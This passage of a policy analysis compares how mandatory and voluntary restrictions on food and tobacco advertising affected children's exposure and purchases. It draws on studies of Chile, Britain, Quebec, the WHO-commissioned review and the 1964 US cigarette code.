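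Between 2017 and 2018, ads for unhealthy food with child-directed content rose by 15%, although the advertising rules had not changed. Most of the increase was in programmes that did not count as attracting children. The researchers suggest that food delivery companies, which were new to the sector, may not have understood the law as well as manufacturers did. Food companies may also have been testing how broadly the authorities would interpret "child-directed".

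The number of these ads halved in 2019, and children's exposure fell sharply. However, 71% of the remaining unhealthy ads had child-directed content, compared with 77% before the law.

In the first year, companies did not increase unhealthy food advertising after 10 pm, when the daily ban ends. The number of these ads shown between 10 pm and midnight fell from 218 to 157 a week, though the drop was too small to pass the study's strict test of statistical significance. The hour after 10 pm still matters because Chilean children aged 4 to 12 did most of their viewing between 8 and 11 pm.

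Chile's television regulator also recorded a falling audience for children's programmes during these years, which would have reduced exposure even without a law. The study has no comparison country from which to estimate the size of this effect. But children's exposure to ads for foods within the limits rose from 129 to 161 GRPs a day between 2016 and 2019, when it should have fallen if children were only watching less television. Lower viewing therefore cannot explain most of the overall reduction, although it probably contributed to the near-disappearance of unhealthy ads from children's programmes. The study did not cover the internet, where companies may have moved some of their advertising.

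### What Chilean companies advertised instead

Much of the advertising moved to products that the law does not restrict. *Beverage industry TV advertising shifts after a stepwise mandatory food marketing restriction* (Mediano Stoltze, Correa and colleagues, 2023) examined drink ads on the same eight channels. Ads for drinks over the final limits almost disappeared, but drink ads overall rose from 20.9% of food ads in 2016 to 26.3% in 2019. Soft drinks featured in 76.3% of drink ads before the law and 84.7% after the daytime ban. Companies promoted sugar-free and reduced-sugar versions instead, often with the same kinds of child-directed content.

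Two leading soft drink brands responded differently to Chile's law. One kept its original drink on sale but advertised mainly its sugar-free versions. The other cut the sugar in its regular drink from 12.1 grams per 100 ml to 4.8 grams, just below the new limit of 5 grams, and could then advertise it under the familiar name. The second response improved the product, but both kept the brand in front of children. Mediano Stoltze and colleagues cite research in which advertising for one product increased demand for the brand's other products. Brand advertising, which the law does not restrict, also rose by 6.9 percentage points as a share of drink ads.

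Cereal packets changed in a similar way. Mediano Stoltze, Reyes and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence of Child-Directed Marketing on Breakfast Cereal Packages*, photographed the packets on sale in six Santiago supermarkets in early 2015 and early 2017. The share with child-directed features fell from 43% to 15% among cereals over the limits and rose from 8% to 30% among cereals within them. A parent who wants children to eat less sugar might welcome this shift of cartoon characters to the healthier cereals.

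Fast food advertising changed much less. Its share of unhealthy food ads on television rose from 11% in 2016 to 30% in 2019, mainly because soft drink and sweet companies had cut their advertising. Many of the fast food ads came from services that deliver for several restaurants.

### The British television rules of 2007 to 2009

Britain restricted television advertising for unhealthy food nearly a decade before Chile, but aimed to leave adult viewing largely alone. Ofcom's *Changes in the nature and balance of television food advertising to children* (2008) sets out the stages. From April 2007, broadcasters could not show ads for unhealthy food in or around programmes made for children or particularly popular with those aged 4 to 9. In January 2008 the rule extended to programmes particularly popular with anyone aged 4 to 15. Children's channels had to phase out these ads by January 2009.

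A programme counts as particularly popular with children if their share of its audience is at least 20% larger than their share of the population. Ofcom calls this an index of 120. Suppose children make up 15% of the population, so the threshold is 18%. A cartoon with 100,000 viewers, 40,000 of them children, is over the threshold at 40%. A talent show with ten million viewers, 1.2 million of them children, is under it at 12%, so a chocolate company may advertise there, even though the show reaches thirty times as many children as the cartoon.

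Ofcom accepts in its *Impact assessment food advertising to children* that the index does not identify the programmes with the largest child audiences. It chose the index to limit the effect on adult viewing. According to *Ofcom* (2009), a news item in *Nutrition & Food Science*, the consumer group Which? welcomed the first results but complained that the rules did not keep Coco the Monkey out of *The X Factor*.

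In its 2008 review, Ofcom estimated that children saw 34% fewer ads for unhealthy food in the year to June 2008 than in 2005. The fall was 39% for ages 4 to 9 and 28% for ages 10 to 15. Exposure during children's programming fell by 63%. Just Food reported at the time that Ofcom's final review, in July 2010, found an overall fall of 37% between 2005 and 2009, with falls of 52% for the younger group and 22% for the older. Ofcom had forecast an overall fall of 41%.

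The 34% estimate depends on a change in how Ofcom classified food. Ofcom had to treat whole categories, such as ready-to-eat cereals, as unhealthy for 2005, but could classify individual products for 2007–08. If the old method is used for both periods, the fall is 18%. Ofcom preferred the larger figure because the old method would overstate unhealthy advertising in 2007–08. But that method probably also overstated it in 2005, which would make the 34% figure too large. The 18% figure could be too small because it misses any shift from unhealthy to healthier products within a category. The true fall is probably between the two.

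The rules did not cause all of the fall. Ofcom's main estimate was that children's viewings of unhealthy ads fell by 4.2 billion, and about 1.9 billion of that drop came from adult programming on the main commercial channels. The number of evening food ads on those channels had held steady, so Ofcom concluded that children were probably watching the channels less. Many had switched to digital channels. Children's viewings of unhealthy ads rose by 133% on the main broadcasters' digital offshoots, such as ITV2 and E4.

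### The dispute over the British results

Adams and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They examined two weeks of advertising in north-east England, in October 2006 and July 2009. They weighted each ad by its length and audience, then calculated what share of the total was for unhealthy food.

The researchers found no significant change in that share for children aged 4 to 15 (odds ratio 1.05, 99% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.12). The viewing totals in the same paper show a rise from 6.1% to 7.0%, an odds ratio of about 1.15, so neither figure shows a fall. For viewers of all ages, the share rose from 5.7% to 8.7%.

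The table compares their results with Ofcom's 2008 review, using Ofcom's preferred estimates.

| Children aged 4 to 15 | Ofcom (2008) | Adams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The whole of 2005 | One week in October 2006 |
| After | July 2007 to June 2008 | One week in July 2009 |
| All food advertising seen | 14% fewer viewings | From 14.2% to 12.6% of advertising |
| Unhealthy share of food advertising, before | 83% | 43% |
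| Unhealthy share of food advertising, after | 64% | 56% |
| Unhealthy food advertising seen | 34% fewer viewings | From 6.1% to 7.0% of advertising |

The studies differ mainly on how much food advertising was unhealthy before the rules began. Ofcom put it at 83%, and Adams and colleagues at 43%. They agree fairly closely on the decline in food advertising as a whole. One study counts viewings and the other measures a share of advertising, but this does not explain why their results disagree. Ofcom found that the total amount of advertising children saw had hardly changed, so a 34% fall in unhealthy food ads should have reduced their share of all advertising by about a third as well.

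Ofcom's estimate is high because it classified whole categories as unhealthy. The estimate by Adams and colleagues may be low because they collected most of their nutrition data in 2009, after manufacturers had improved some recipes. They also could not identify the exact product in almost half of the food ads, so they used data for the best-selling version or an average. Advertisers may have begun to cut back between 2005 and October 2006, because the government had been calling for change since 2003. One week in autumn and one week in summer can also differ for reasons unrelated to the rules.

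Compliance with the rules was high. In the 2009 week, Adams and colleagues found only one broadcast of one unhealthy ad, with very few viewers, among the ads that were covered by the rules and whose food they could identify. They inferred that companies had moved advertising to programmes and channels the rules did not cover, though they did not follow individual campaigns.

Ofcom's data supports that inference. Food ads moved from children's to adult programmes, and their total number increased as new channels opened. In 2008 Ofcom calculated that removing food ads from children's channels could bring the fall in children's exposure to 45% if none of the ads moved elsewhere. The fall in 2009 was 37%. Among children aged 10 to 15, exposure seems to have risen again after the first review. The Drum's *Ofcom 'satisfied' with current HFSS advertising restrictions* (2010) linked the smaller fall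 in this group to their viewing of adult programmes.

The evidence supports a modest reduction in exposure for younger children, who watch more children's television, and a smaller, less certain one for older children. The rules almost certainly reduced exposure by less than Ofcom's headline figures.

### Characters and celebrities in British food ads

The British rules also restricted persuasive techniques, but only in unhealthy food ads aimed at children of primary school age or younger. Those ads could no longer use celebrities, free gifts, health claims or characters licensed from films or programmes. Companies could still use their own characters, such as Tony the Tiger. The table shows how the number of times children saw each technique changed between 2005 and 2007–08, according to Ofcom's 2008 review. It covers all food ads because Ofcom could not separate out the unhealthy ones.

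| Technique | Restricted? | Children's programming | Adult programming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed characters | Yes | −70% | −66% | −69% |
| Celebrities | Yes | −62% | +37% | +22% |
| Promotions, such as free gifts | Yes | −63% | +5% | −36% |
| Health claims | Yes | −59% | −2% | −18% |
| Brands' own characters | No | −49% | −10% | −36% |
| Other characters | No | −18% | +16% | −4% |

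Brands' own characters became much rarer in children's programming even though the content rules allowed them. The ban on placing unhealthy ads there probably explains most of the decline, because it applied to those ads regardless of which characters they used. Licensed characters also declined in adult programming, so companies seem to have dropped them from campaigns altogether.

By contrast, the use of celebrities grew, entirely in adult programming. Ofcom was not greatly concerned because many of them appealed mainly to adults, such as the retired cricketer Ian Botham for Shredded Wheat and the actor William Shatner for All-Bran. That is reasonable for those two, but Ofcom did not report how much of the growth came from celebrities whom children admired. The use of celebrities continued in later years, according to FoodNavigator's *Children seeing fewer 'high fat' food adverts, says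 UK watchdog* (2010).

Food advertising revenue fell significantly on children's channels, but their total advertising revenue rose between 2005 and 2007–08. On the main commercial channels, food advertising revenue fell by only 6%.

British children's exposure continued to fall in the following decade. The average child saw 35.5 television ads a week for food and soft drinks in 2008 and 17.8 in 2018, according to the ASA. Most of the drop was probably because children watched less television, since the number of television ads of all kinds that they saw fell by 35%. The UK government's *Equality assessment introducing further advertising restrictions on TV and online* estimated that children still saw unhealthy food ads 3.6 billion times on television in 2017, and 0.7 billion times online. Wider government restrictions took effect in January 2026.

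### Restricted hours in South Korea

South Korea banned unhealthy food ads during children's programmes and on all television between 5 and 7 pm. Children's exposure to these ads fell by 82% in the restricted programmes, according to a Korean study cited in *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better*.

That figure shows that the rule worked where it applied, as Britain's did in children's programming, but not how much children's total exposure changed. Two hours in the early evening cover only part of a child's viewing, and an ad that moves from 6.30 to 7.30 pm may reach many of the same children. Chile's daytime ban leaves less room for such shifts because it runs for sixteen hours.

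*The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure* (Alfraidi, Alafif and Alsukait, 2023) describes a study of Irish television after Ireland restricted food advertising to children. Children's networks such as Nickelodeon carried one food ad every two hours, while general commercial channels carried one every 10 to 15 minutes. The study has no figures from before the restrictions, so part of this difference between restricted and unrestricted channels may have existed already.

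### Quebec's ban and fast-food purchases

Quebec's 1980 ban on advertising to children covers almost any product, so it needs no nutrient profile model. The most influential evaluation of the ban, *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis, 2011), used surveys of household spending between 1984 and 1992 to estimate its effect on fast-food purchases.

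Dhar and Baylis used the fact that the ban protected some Quebec children more than others, because differences in culture and diet would make a direct comparison with neighbouring Ontario unreliable. French-speaking children mostly watched stations based in the province, which had to obey the ban. English-speaking children could also watch stations from Ontario and the United States, which carried advertising to children. The ban should therefore have had its largest effect on French-speaking Quebec families with children.

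Their method, a triple-difference design, subtracts other likely causes one at a time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of French-speaking Quebec households with children buy fast food in a given week, compared with 28% of those without. Among English-speaking Quebec households, the figures are 38% and 32%. The gap between households with and without children is 2 percentage points in the first group and 6 in the second, a difference of 4 points. Language or culture might explain part of that difference, so the researchers check whether it also appears in Ontario, which had no ban. If the difference there is 1 point, they attribute the other 3 to the ban.

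Dhar and Baylis estimated that the ban made affected households 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. Households that did buy it spent about as much as before. Fast-food spending fell by an estimated US$88 million a year.

This is stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour than a simple comparison of provinces, but it depends on the assumption that the groups had followed the expected pattern before the ban. The study cannot show this because its surveys began four years after the ban. If French-speaking Quebec families with children already bought less fast food for a reason that the comparison groups do not capture, the estimate is too high. The study also did not measure what children saw or what they ate.

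Dhar and Baylis concluded that advertising bans can work if media markets do not overlap. In the 1980s, language separated many Quebec children from media outside the province, which kept them under its law. Online platforms have made this separation much rarer, so a local rule on chatbot advertising could miss promotions that children receive from abroad.

### Purchases and diets after Chile's law

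Chilean households bought less of the restricted food after 2016. In the studies that Alfraidi and colleagues reviewed, total calories purchased fell by 4%, sugar by 10%, saturated fat by 4% and sodium by 5%. According to research cited in the drinks study by Mediano Stoltze and colleagues, purchases of drinks over the limits fell by 23.7%, while purchases of other drinks rose by 4.8%.

These figures reflect the effects of the whole law. Warning labels may have put shoppers off, and recipe changes reduced the sugar in some products that people kept buying. Several of the studies could not separate these effects from those of the advertising restrictions.

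An advertising rule in London came with fewer other measures. After Transport for London restricted unhealthy food ads on its network, households bought 6.7% less energy from unhealthy products, in relative terms, according to Alfraidi and colleagues. The restriction covered ads that adults saw as well as children, which may matter for children's diets too because adults do most of the buying.

In *TV advertising and dietary intake in adolescents*, Jensen, Dillman Carpentier and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the role of advertising in Chile. They followed 721 young people in Santiago, aged 12 to 14 in 2016, from just before the law began to a year after. Participants reported which channels they watched and when. The researchers combined these reports with recordings to estimate how many minutes of unhealthy food advertising each person saw. Dietitians asked participants what they had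 eaten in the previous 24 hours.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which divides the change in diet into two parts. The indirect part passes through advertising, and the direct part covers everything else:

indirect effect = change in advertising seen after the law × change in unhealthy food eaten per minute of advertising

Suppose the law reduced exposure by 4 minutes a week, and each weekly minute of exposure was associated with an extra 5 kcal of unhealthy food a day. The indirect effect would be the product of these two numbers, a reduction of 20 kcal a day. If either number were close to zero, the indirect effect would be too.

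Exposure fell by an average of 58%, according to an earlier analysis, but the study found no evidence that the fall in television advertising explained changes in diet. The link between advertising and eating was already weak before the law. The third of participants who saw the most unhealthy food advertising ate 576 kcal of unhealthy food a day, compared with 561 kcal for the third who saw the least, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

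Unhealthy eating fell among adolescents with low exposure to advertising before the law, but not among those with high exposure. This also differs from what we would expect if less advertising had improved diets, since the high-exposure group should then have improved most.

This does not show that advertising has no effect on diet. For most participants, the researchers had one day of food recall in each year, which is a poor guide to what a person usually eats. They estimated exposure from participants' own reports of their viewing. Random errors in these reports of diet and viewing tend to hide a real relationship. Before the law, participants saw an average of only 7.5 minutes of unhealthy food advertising a week on television, so even a large percentage reduction removed just a few minutes. The researchers did not measure online advertising, and the study ended before the daytime ban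 began.

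## Comparing voluntary and mandatory codes across all the studies

Children's exposure to unhealthy food advertising fell sharply after Chile's law and less clearly after Britain's. It also fell under some voluntary pledges, though the pledges may have had little to do with the decline. Boyland and colleagues reviewed the evaluations for the WHO in 2022, and in 2025 Boyland still called that review the most recent and comprehensive global synthesis. In a newer report, the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe (2026) examines rules in seven countries and argues for binding law, but it does not pool the results of separate studies.

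The 2022 review included 44 studies, all observational, from 31,063 screened titles. One study was from Mexico and the rest were from high-income countries. Thirty-three covered television, four covered websites and four covered packaging. The searches ended in March 2020, so the review does not cover the main evaluation of Chile's daytime ban or the American television figures up to 2022.

### Counting results by direction

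Boyland and colleagues could not average effect sizes across studies, as reviewers usually do, because the studies used too many different measures, including ads per hour, gross rating points (GRPs) and the share of food ads that promoted unhealthy products. Many studies also lacked the statistics needed to convert one measure into another. They instead counted how many results went in each direction, a method called vote counting.

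Each study got one vote on each outcome it reported, such as exposure or power. If a study had several measures of exposure, the reviewers chose the most comprehensive. They put each result into one of five categories: clearly favourable to the policy, possibly favourable, no difference, possibly unfavourable or clearly unfavourable. They then tested whether the share of favourable results differed from half.

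Counting the studies on each side shows whether results lean one way, but not how large the effects are. If exposure fell by 70%, 3% and 2% in three studies and rose by 1% in each of three others, the count is a tie, even though one of the policies may have worked very well. A small study also counts as much as a large one.

The results being counted are also not independent of one another. Of the 33 studies that compared exposure under a policy with exposure under none, 12 concern the American pledge, the CFBAI. Ofcom's two reviews of the same British rules count separately. Ten of the 13 favourable results had no statistical test.

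The choice of measure can also decide the vote. Britain's rules count as favourable on power because the reviewers used Ofcom's figures for licensed characters, whose use fell. The use of celebrities rose over the same period, so choosing that measure would have reversed the vote. Boyland and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

### Results for exposure and power

Of the 33 studies, 13 leaned towards lower exposure under a policy (39%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 58%). Fourteen leaned towards higher exposure, and six found no difference.

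The results for power were worse, with only four of 16 studies favourable. All 11 unfavourable results came from studies of voluntary codes.

Boyland and colleagues report that mandatory rules had more favourable than unfavourable results compared with no policy, and that the opposite was true of voluntary codes. The table below sorts the exposure results by study design, based on their descriptions of the individual studies. "Favourable" and "unfavourable" include clear and possible effects.

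| Type of code and comparison | Favourable | No difference | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, before and after | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Voluntary, before and after | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Voluntary, signatories against other companies | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Voluntary, both comparisons | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Mandatory rules did better overall, with favourable results in five of seven studies (71%), compared with eight of 26 (31%) for voluntary codes. But most of the gap comes from 12 studies of voluntary codes that only compared signatories with other companies, a comparison that is impossible when a law binds every company. Without those 12, voluntary codes had favourable results in eight of 14 studies (57%). Mandatory rules would have had the same share if one of their five favourable studies had gone the other way.

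Some of the favourable results for mandatory rules are also narrow. The South Korean result covers only the restricted hours, and one of the two Chilean results comes from counting cereal packets in supermarkets rather than advertisements.

Boyland and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on exposure and power as very low, the lowest of four levels on the standard GRADE scale. Observational studies start one level higher, at low, because something other than the policy may explain their results. The reviewers then lowered the rating because the results conflicted so much. They argue that GRADE may understate the certainty here because it favours randomised trials. This is a fair point, since governments rarely assign advertising laws at random, but the results still conflict.

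### The four direct comparisons

Only four studies compared a mandatory rule directly with a voluntary code. Boyland and colleagues conclude that favourable effects were more likely under the mandatory rules.

The evidence on exposure gives this conclusion little support. Three of the four studies measured exposure. Subtracting the review's other comparisons from its overall totals shows that one clearly favoured the mandatory rule, one found no difference and one clearly favoured the voluntary code. The fourth study, by Dhar and Baylis, measured fast-food purchases and favoured the mandatory rule.

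Three of the four studies, including Dhar and Baylis's, concern Quebec. Its law bans almost all advertising to children, whatever the product, so it differs from most voluntary food codes in scope as well as legal force. Dhar and Baylis's data end in 1992, 16 years before Canada's food pledge began. Their study is evidence that a broad ban can reduce purchases, but it doesn't show that the same restrictions would have failed if they had been voluntary.

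### Legal force and strictness

Boyland and colleagues also compared codes by their features. The table shows how many studies of each kind of code had favourable results on exposure, and the last column shows how closely these features overlap with legal force.

| Feature of the code | Favourable results | Type of code studied |
|---|---|---|
| Protects children over 12 | 6 of 8 | Seven mandatory, one voluntary |
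| Protects only children aged 12 or under | 7 of 25 | All voluntary |
| Nutrient profile model | 2 of 3 | All mandatory, and all the same British rules |
| Uniform criteria for each food category | 7 of 14 | At least ten voluntary |
| Each company's own criteria | 4 of 14 | Company pledges |
| Covers television | 12 of 29 | Six mandatory, 23 voluntary |
| Covers digital marketing | 0 of 3 | All voluntary |

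All seven studies of mandatory rules examined codes that protect some children over 12. The 25 studies of codes limited to younger children all examined voluntary ones, so these studies cannot show whether the higher age limit or legal force explains the difference in results. The only voluntary code that protects some children over 12 had a favourable result, but one study is too few to tell which.

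The evidence for nutrient profile models is weaker than the table suggests. All three studies evaluated the British television rules, and Ofcom, which wrote those rules, carried out the two with favourable results. Adams and colleagues carried out the third and found no significant change.

Nutrition criteria allow a slightly better test because most of the codes with uniform criteria were voluntary. The four studies of mandatory rules outside Britain, two of them from Chile, probably also belong in the uniform group, and three of the four had favourable results. Excluding them, four of ten studies of voluntary codes with uniform criteria had favourable results, compared with four of 14 studies of voluntary codes with company-written criteria. This suggests some benefit from common definitions, but the numbers are too small to rely on.

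The three digital studies all covered websites and compared signatories with other companies. They do not include social media or in-game advertising, and they provide no evidence about how a mandatory rule would work online.

### Comparing signatories with other companies

Comparing signatories with other companies can make a pledge look harmful even when it works. Suppose a large cereal company shows children 100 ads a week and signs a pledge, while a small competitor shows them 20 and does not sign. A year later, the large company shows 60 and the small one still shows 20. A before-and-after study would find that the signatory cut its advertising by 40%, but a study that looked only at the second year would find that it advertised three times as much as its competitor.

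Evaluations of the American pledge show the same conflict. The review includes three earlier studies led by Lisa Powell. Two compared children's exposure before and after the pledge began and found possibly favourable results. The third compared signatories with other companies and found a possibly unfavourable result. Boyland and colleagues note that the two groups of companies may differ in size and in the products they sell, so before-and-after studies may be more informative.

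Before-and-after studies also have a weakness, because falling television audiences can make both mandatory and voluntary codes look more effective than they were. The best design combines the two comparisons, but only four of the exposure studies used it. Two of them had favourable results and two found no difference.

Findings also differ sharply depending on who carried out the study. In *The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products*, Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein (2013) found that peer-reviewed papers reported that children in several countries still saw a lot of advertising for less healthy food, while industry-sponsored reports found very high compliance with voluntary codes. Both findings can be true, as the American pledge shows. None of the 44 studies in the 2022 review stated that the food industry had funded it.

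The overall counts favour mandatory rules over self-regulation, but the comparison depends heavily on study design. Boyland's 2025 statement that evaluations "consistently" find mandatory approaches more effective is therefore too strong.

### Purchases and national sales

The evidence on purchases is somewhat more consistent, and the reviewers rated its certainty as low rather than very low. Four studies compared purchases with and without a policy, and three had clearly favourable results. After Britain's television rules took effect, households with children spent £6.20 less per person each quarter on unhealthy food and £2.70 less on unhealthy drinks.

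But the other two favourable studies concern voluntary codes. American households with children bought bubble gum less often after the CFBAI began, and families in Singapore kept less unhealthy food at home after a code took effect there. San Francisco's ordinance on toys in children's meals was mandatory, but restaurants sold more of those meals afterwards.

A larger study, *The impact of junk food marketing regulations on food sales* (Kovic, Noel and colleagues, 2018), compared packaged food sales in 79 countries in 2002 and 2016. It counted six product groups as junk food, including confectionery, savoury snacks and breakfast cereals, and sorted the countries by the television rules introduced between 2003 and 2014.

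| Rules on junk food advertising | Countries | Sales per person, 2002 | Sales per person, 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mandatory rule | 16 | 82.7 kg | 75.3 kg | −8.9% |
| Voluntary codes only | 33 | 78.1 kg | 79.4 kg | +1.7% |
| None | 30 | 44.0 kg | 50.1 kg | +13.9% |

The differences remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each country's level of development, corruption and median age. They analysed soft drinks separately and found no significant association with any type of policy after adjustment.

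The countries without rules are a poor comparison group. They started with about half the sales of the others, and many were developing countries where the market for packaged food was still growing. Comparing countries with mandatory codes to those with voluntary codes is better because the two groups had similar levels of development and similar sales in 2002.

Even so, the study cannot show that the rules caused the fall. It used sales figures from only two years, while the policies began at different times between 2004 and 2014, so some of the change may have come before a country's rules took effect. The study also did not account for other measures against obesity, which governments that restrict advertising may be more likely to adopt. In addition, the product groups included some healthier foods.

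In this study too, mandatory rules tended to be stricter. Half of the 16 countries with mandatory rules had standard nutrition criteria for all advertisers, compared with three of the 33 that relied on voluntary codes. Sales fell by 8.6% in the countries with standard criteria and rose by 0.7% in those with looser guidance. That gap is close to the one between mandatory and voluntary countries, and the study has too few countries to separate the effect of legal force from that of strictness.

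Kovic and colleagues report that 90% of the 49 countries with any policy had at least one industry pledge, so at least 11 of the 16 countries with mandatory rules must also have had one. The study therefore mainly compares a law plus a pledge with voluntary codes alone.

In the sales data, countries whose rules protected children aged 13 or older did no better than those whose rules stopped at 12, although the exposure studies had suggested a large difference. Monitoring and enforcement also made no significant difference. But the researchers defined enforcement so broadly that expulsion from a trade scheme counted alongside fines and imprisonment, which would tend to hide any effect of stronger penalties.

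Bridget Kelly of the University of Wollongong led another international study, which compared television advertising in 22 countries. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Kelly said that countries with industry codes had worse rates of junk food advertising than countries with no regulations. This doesn't show that the codes increased advertising, because food companies have more reason to set up a code in countries where they already advertise heavily and face public criticism for it.

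### The WHO guideline of 2023

The WHO used the 2022 review as its main evidence on policy effects when it updated its advice to governments. WHO's *Policies to protect children from the harmful impact of food marketing* (2023) recommends that restrictions on unhealthy food marketing should:

- be mandatory;
- protect children of all ages, which generally means everyone under 18;
- use a nutrient profile model led by government;
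- be broad enough to limit displacement to other media, other programmes or older age groups;
- restrict the power of marketing as well as exposure to it.

In May 2022, only 60 countries had any policy restricting food marketing to children, and 20 of those had mandatory rules.

The WHO's recommendation is conditional, which is weaker than the form it uses when it is confident of the balance between benefits and harms. The expert group chose this form because the certainty of the evidence was very low, although it judged the benefits of restrictions to be moderate and the harms trivial. It also considered factors that the policy evaluations did not measure, such as cost, health inequality and children's rights.

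Francesco Branca, then the WHO's nutrition director, was firmer at the launch, saying that calls for responsible marketing had "not had a meaningful impact" (UN Geneva, 2023). That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on voluntary codes, but it does not follow that a law with the same wording would do much better.

Suppose Congress had turned the American pledge into law but kept its definition of children's programmes, and every company had stopped advertising food during those programmes. Children aged 6 to 11 would still have seen about 95% of the television food ads they saw in 2022, according to Powell and colleagues' figures.

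Legal force may still matter indirectly, because governments can impose restrictions that companies are unlikely to accept voluntarily. The American pledge still does not cover most family television almost 20 years after it began, while Chile restricted advertising there within two years of its law taking effect. A broad mandatory rule is therefore the most promising option for food, although the studies cannot show how much of its advantage would come from its breadth and how much from its legal force.

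The WHO limited the evidence for its guideline to food. It notes that this makes it harder to draw on evidence about the marketing of other products, and suggests that policymakers may look to that broader evidence for further support.

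## Tobacco: from the industry's own code to advertising bans

American tobacco companies wrote their own advertising code more than 40 years before American food companies did. Governments have also restricted tobacco advertising more than food advertising, and many now ban nearly all promotion of cigarettes. Researchers can therefore compare narrow bans with broad ones, but most have measured how much people smoke, and few have measured how many advertisements children see.

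### The Cigarette Advertising Code of 1964

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, who speaks for the government on public health, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer. In March the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held hearings on a proposed rule requiring health warnings on packets and in advertisements. According to EBSCO, the industry announced a voluntary code within a month of the hearings. Time magazine called the code "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls. The nine companies behind it had first checked with the Justice Department that their agreement would not lead to an antitrust case.

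Pontius (1966), in *Decision and Aftermath*, a master's thesis on the code, reprints the full text. These were its main rules on young people:

- Cigarette ads could not appear in programmes or publications "directed primarily" to under-21s, in the commercial breaks just before or after such programmes, in school or college media, or in comics.
- Companies could not give free cigarettes to under-21s or hand them out on campuses.
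- Smokers in ads, including drawn ones, had to look at least 25.
- Ads could not show athletes as smokers or use testimonials from anyone with special appeal to under-21s.
- Ads could not present smoking as essential to social prominence, distinction, success or sexual attraction.

Companies normally had to submit each ad to an administrator before running it. The administrator had the final say on whether an ad complied, and could not work for a tobacco company or own shares in one. In June 1964 the companies gave the job to Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, according to Time's *Tobacco*. A company that broke the code could owe up to $100,000 for each violation, roughly $1 million in today's money, as "liquidated damages", a sum that the parties to a contract agree in advance. Only the administrator could bring a claim, so parents and health charities could not enforce the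 code.

On paper the code was much stricter than the American food pledge, which protects only under-13s, relies on checks after ads have run and has expulsion as its main sanction. But it set no figure for when a programme counted as "directed primarily" to under-21s, so companies could keep advertising during popular family shows. The word "essential" also made the code easy to satisfy, since an ad could surround a smoker with success and admirers without claiming that cigarettes were essential to either. The trade magazine *Advertising Age* later named the Marlboro Man the top advertising icon of the century, according to *Key Principles of Tobacco Promotion and Rationales for Regulation*, a chapter in a US government monograph, although *Time* had thought the code might put an end to the rugged Marlboro men.

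### How the code lost its force

The pressure behind the code soon eased. Cigarette shipments in April 1964 were almost 5% higher than a year earlier. The FTC issued its rule on warnings in June, but in 1965 Congress replaced it with a law that required warnings on packets but not in advertisements.

The companies' agreement broke down publicly in 1966. The code allowed claims about tar and nicotine only under strict conditions, such as a disclaimer that the administrator had approved. On 25 March the FTC told the companies that it would accept factual statements of tar and nicotine content. Within a week one of them, Lorillard, resigned from the code and was reportedly preparing a campaign based on such figures. Meyner refused to accept the FTC's change of policy. In May another company, American Tobacco, began to advertise a brand whose packet listed its tar and nicotine content.

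Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, an FTC working paper, explains why such agreements tend to fail. Cigarette makers collectively do best if nobody mentions health. But a single company can gain by hinting that its own brand is less dangerous, because it wins customers from its rivals while the whole industry shares the sales lost by frightening smokers. Smaller companies can gain the most this way and risk the least. Calfee also argues that suppressing tar figures harmed smokers by slowing the move to weaker cigarettes. Later research undermined that argument by showing that many smokers of low-tar brands inhaled more deeply to make up for the lost nicotine.

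In *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996) reviewed the following three decades of advertising and concluded that companies had regularly violated the code's main provisions and had quietly dismantled its enforcement soon after adopting it. The revised code of 1990 omitted the enforcement provisions, yet the companies still cited the code as evidence that they did not need regulation. A historical review cannot establish how often companies violated the code, but nobody disputes that the enforcement provisions disappeared.

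Company documents show a similar use of voluntary codes elsewhere. In 1995 an industry representative in Dubai proposed a code for the Middle East that "can be used as a demonstration of responsibility with Government", according to *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*. In India, the industry promoted its own code before the health ministry introduced a bill in December 1994 to ban tobacco advertising. *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* reports that the industry rejected a stricter proposal from the country's advertising standards council, partly because the proposal banned celebrity testimonials.

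### Joe Camel

In the late 1980s R.J. Reynolds began to advertise Camel cigarettes in the United States with Joe Camel, a cartoon camel who wore sunglasses and played pool. In the best-known study of the character, published in *JAMA* in 1991, Paul Fischer and colleagues asked 229 children aged 3 to 6 at preschools in Georgia to match 22 brand logos to pictures of 12 products. Random guessing would have matched a given logo correctly about 8% of the time. About 30% of the three-year-olds and 91.3% of the six-year-olds matched Joe Camel to a cigarette. The six-year-olds recognized him about as often as they recognized the Disney Channel's Mickey Mouse logo.

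The study measured recognition, and a child can recognise a cigarette brand while disliking cigarettes. Separate evidence suggests that the campaign drew teenagers who already smoked to Camel. In surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of adolescent smokers who usually bought Camel rose from 8.1% in 1989 to 13.3% in 1993, while Marlboro's fell from 68.7% to 60.0%. This fits the industry's argument that advertising only leads smokers to switch brands, although it does not rule out an effect on how many teenagers start smoking.

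The companies' internal documents suggest that they marketed to young people while publicly denying it. *Key Principles of Tobacco Promotion* quotes a Philip Morris researcher who wrote in 1981 that "today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer". Market research for Lorillard described the high school student as "the base of our business".

The 1964 code might not have stopped Joe Camel even if the companies had obeyed it. It barred cigarette ads from comics but did not ban cartoons, and the camel dressed and behaved like an adult. An active administrator might have objected that the character appealed to people under 21, but by 1990 the code no longer provided for an administrator. The FTC filed a complaint about the campaign in May 1997, and R.J. Reynolds dropped the character that July.

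### Where the money went after the broadcast ban

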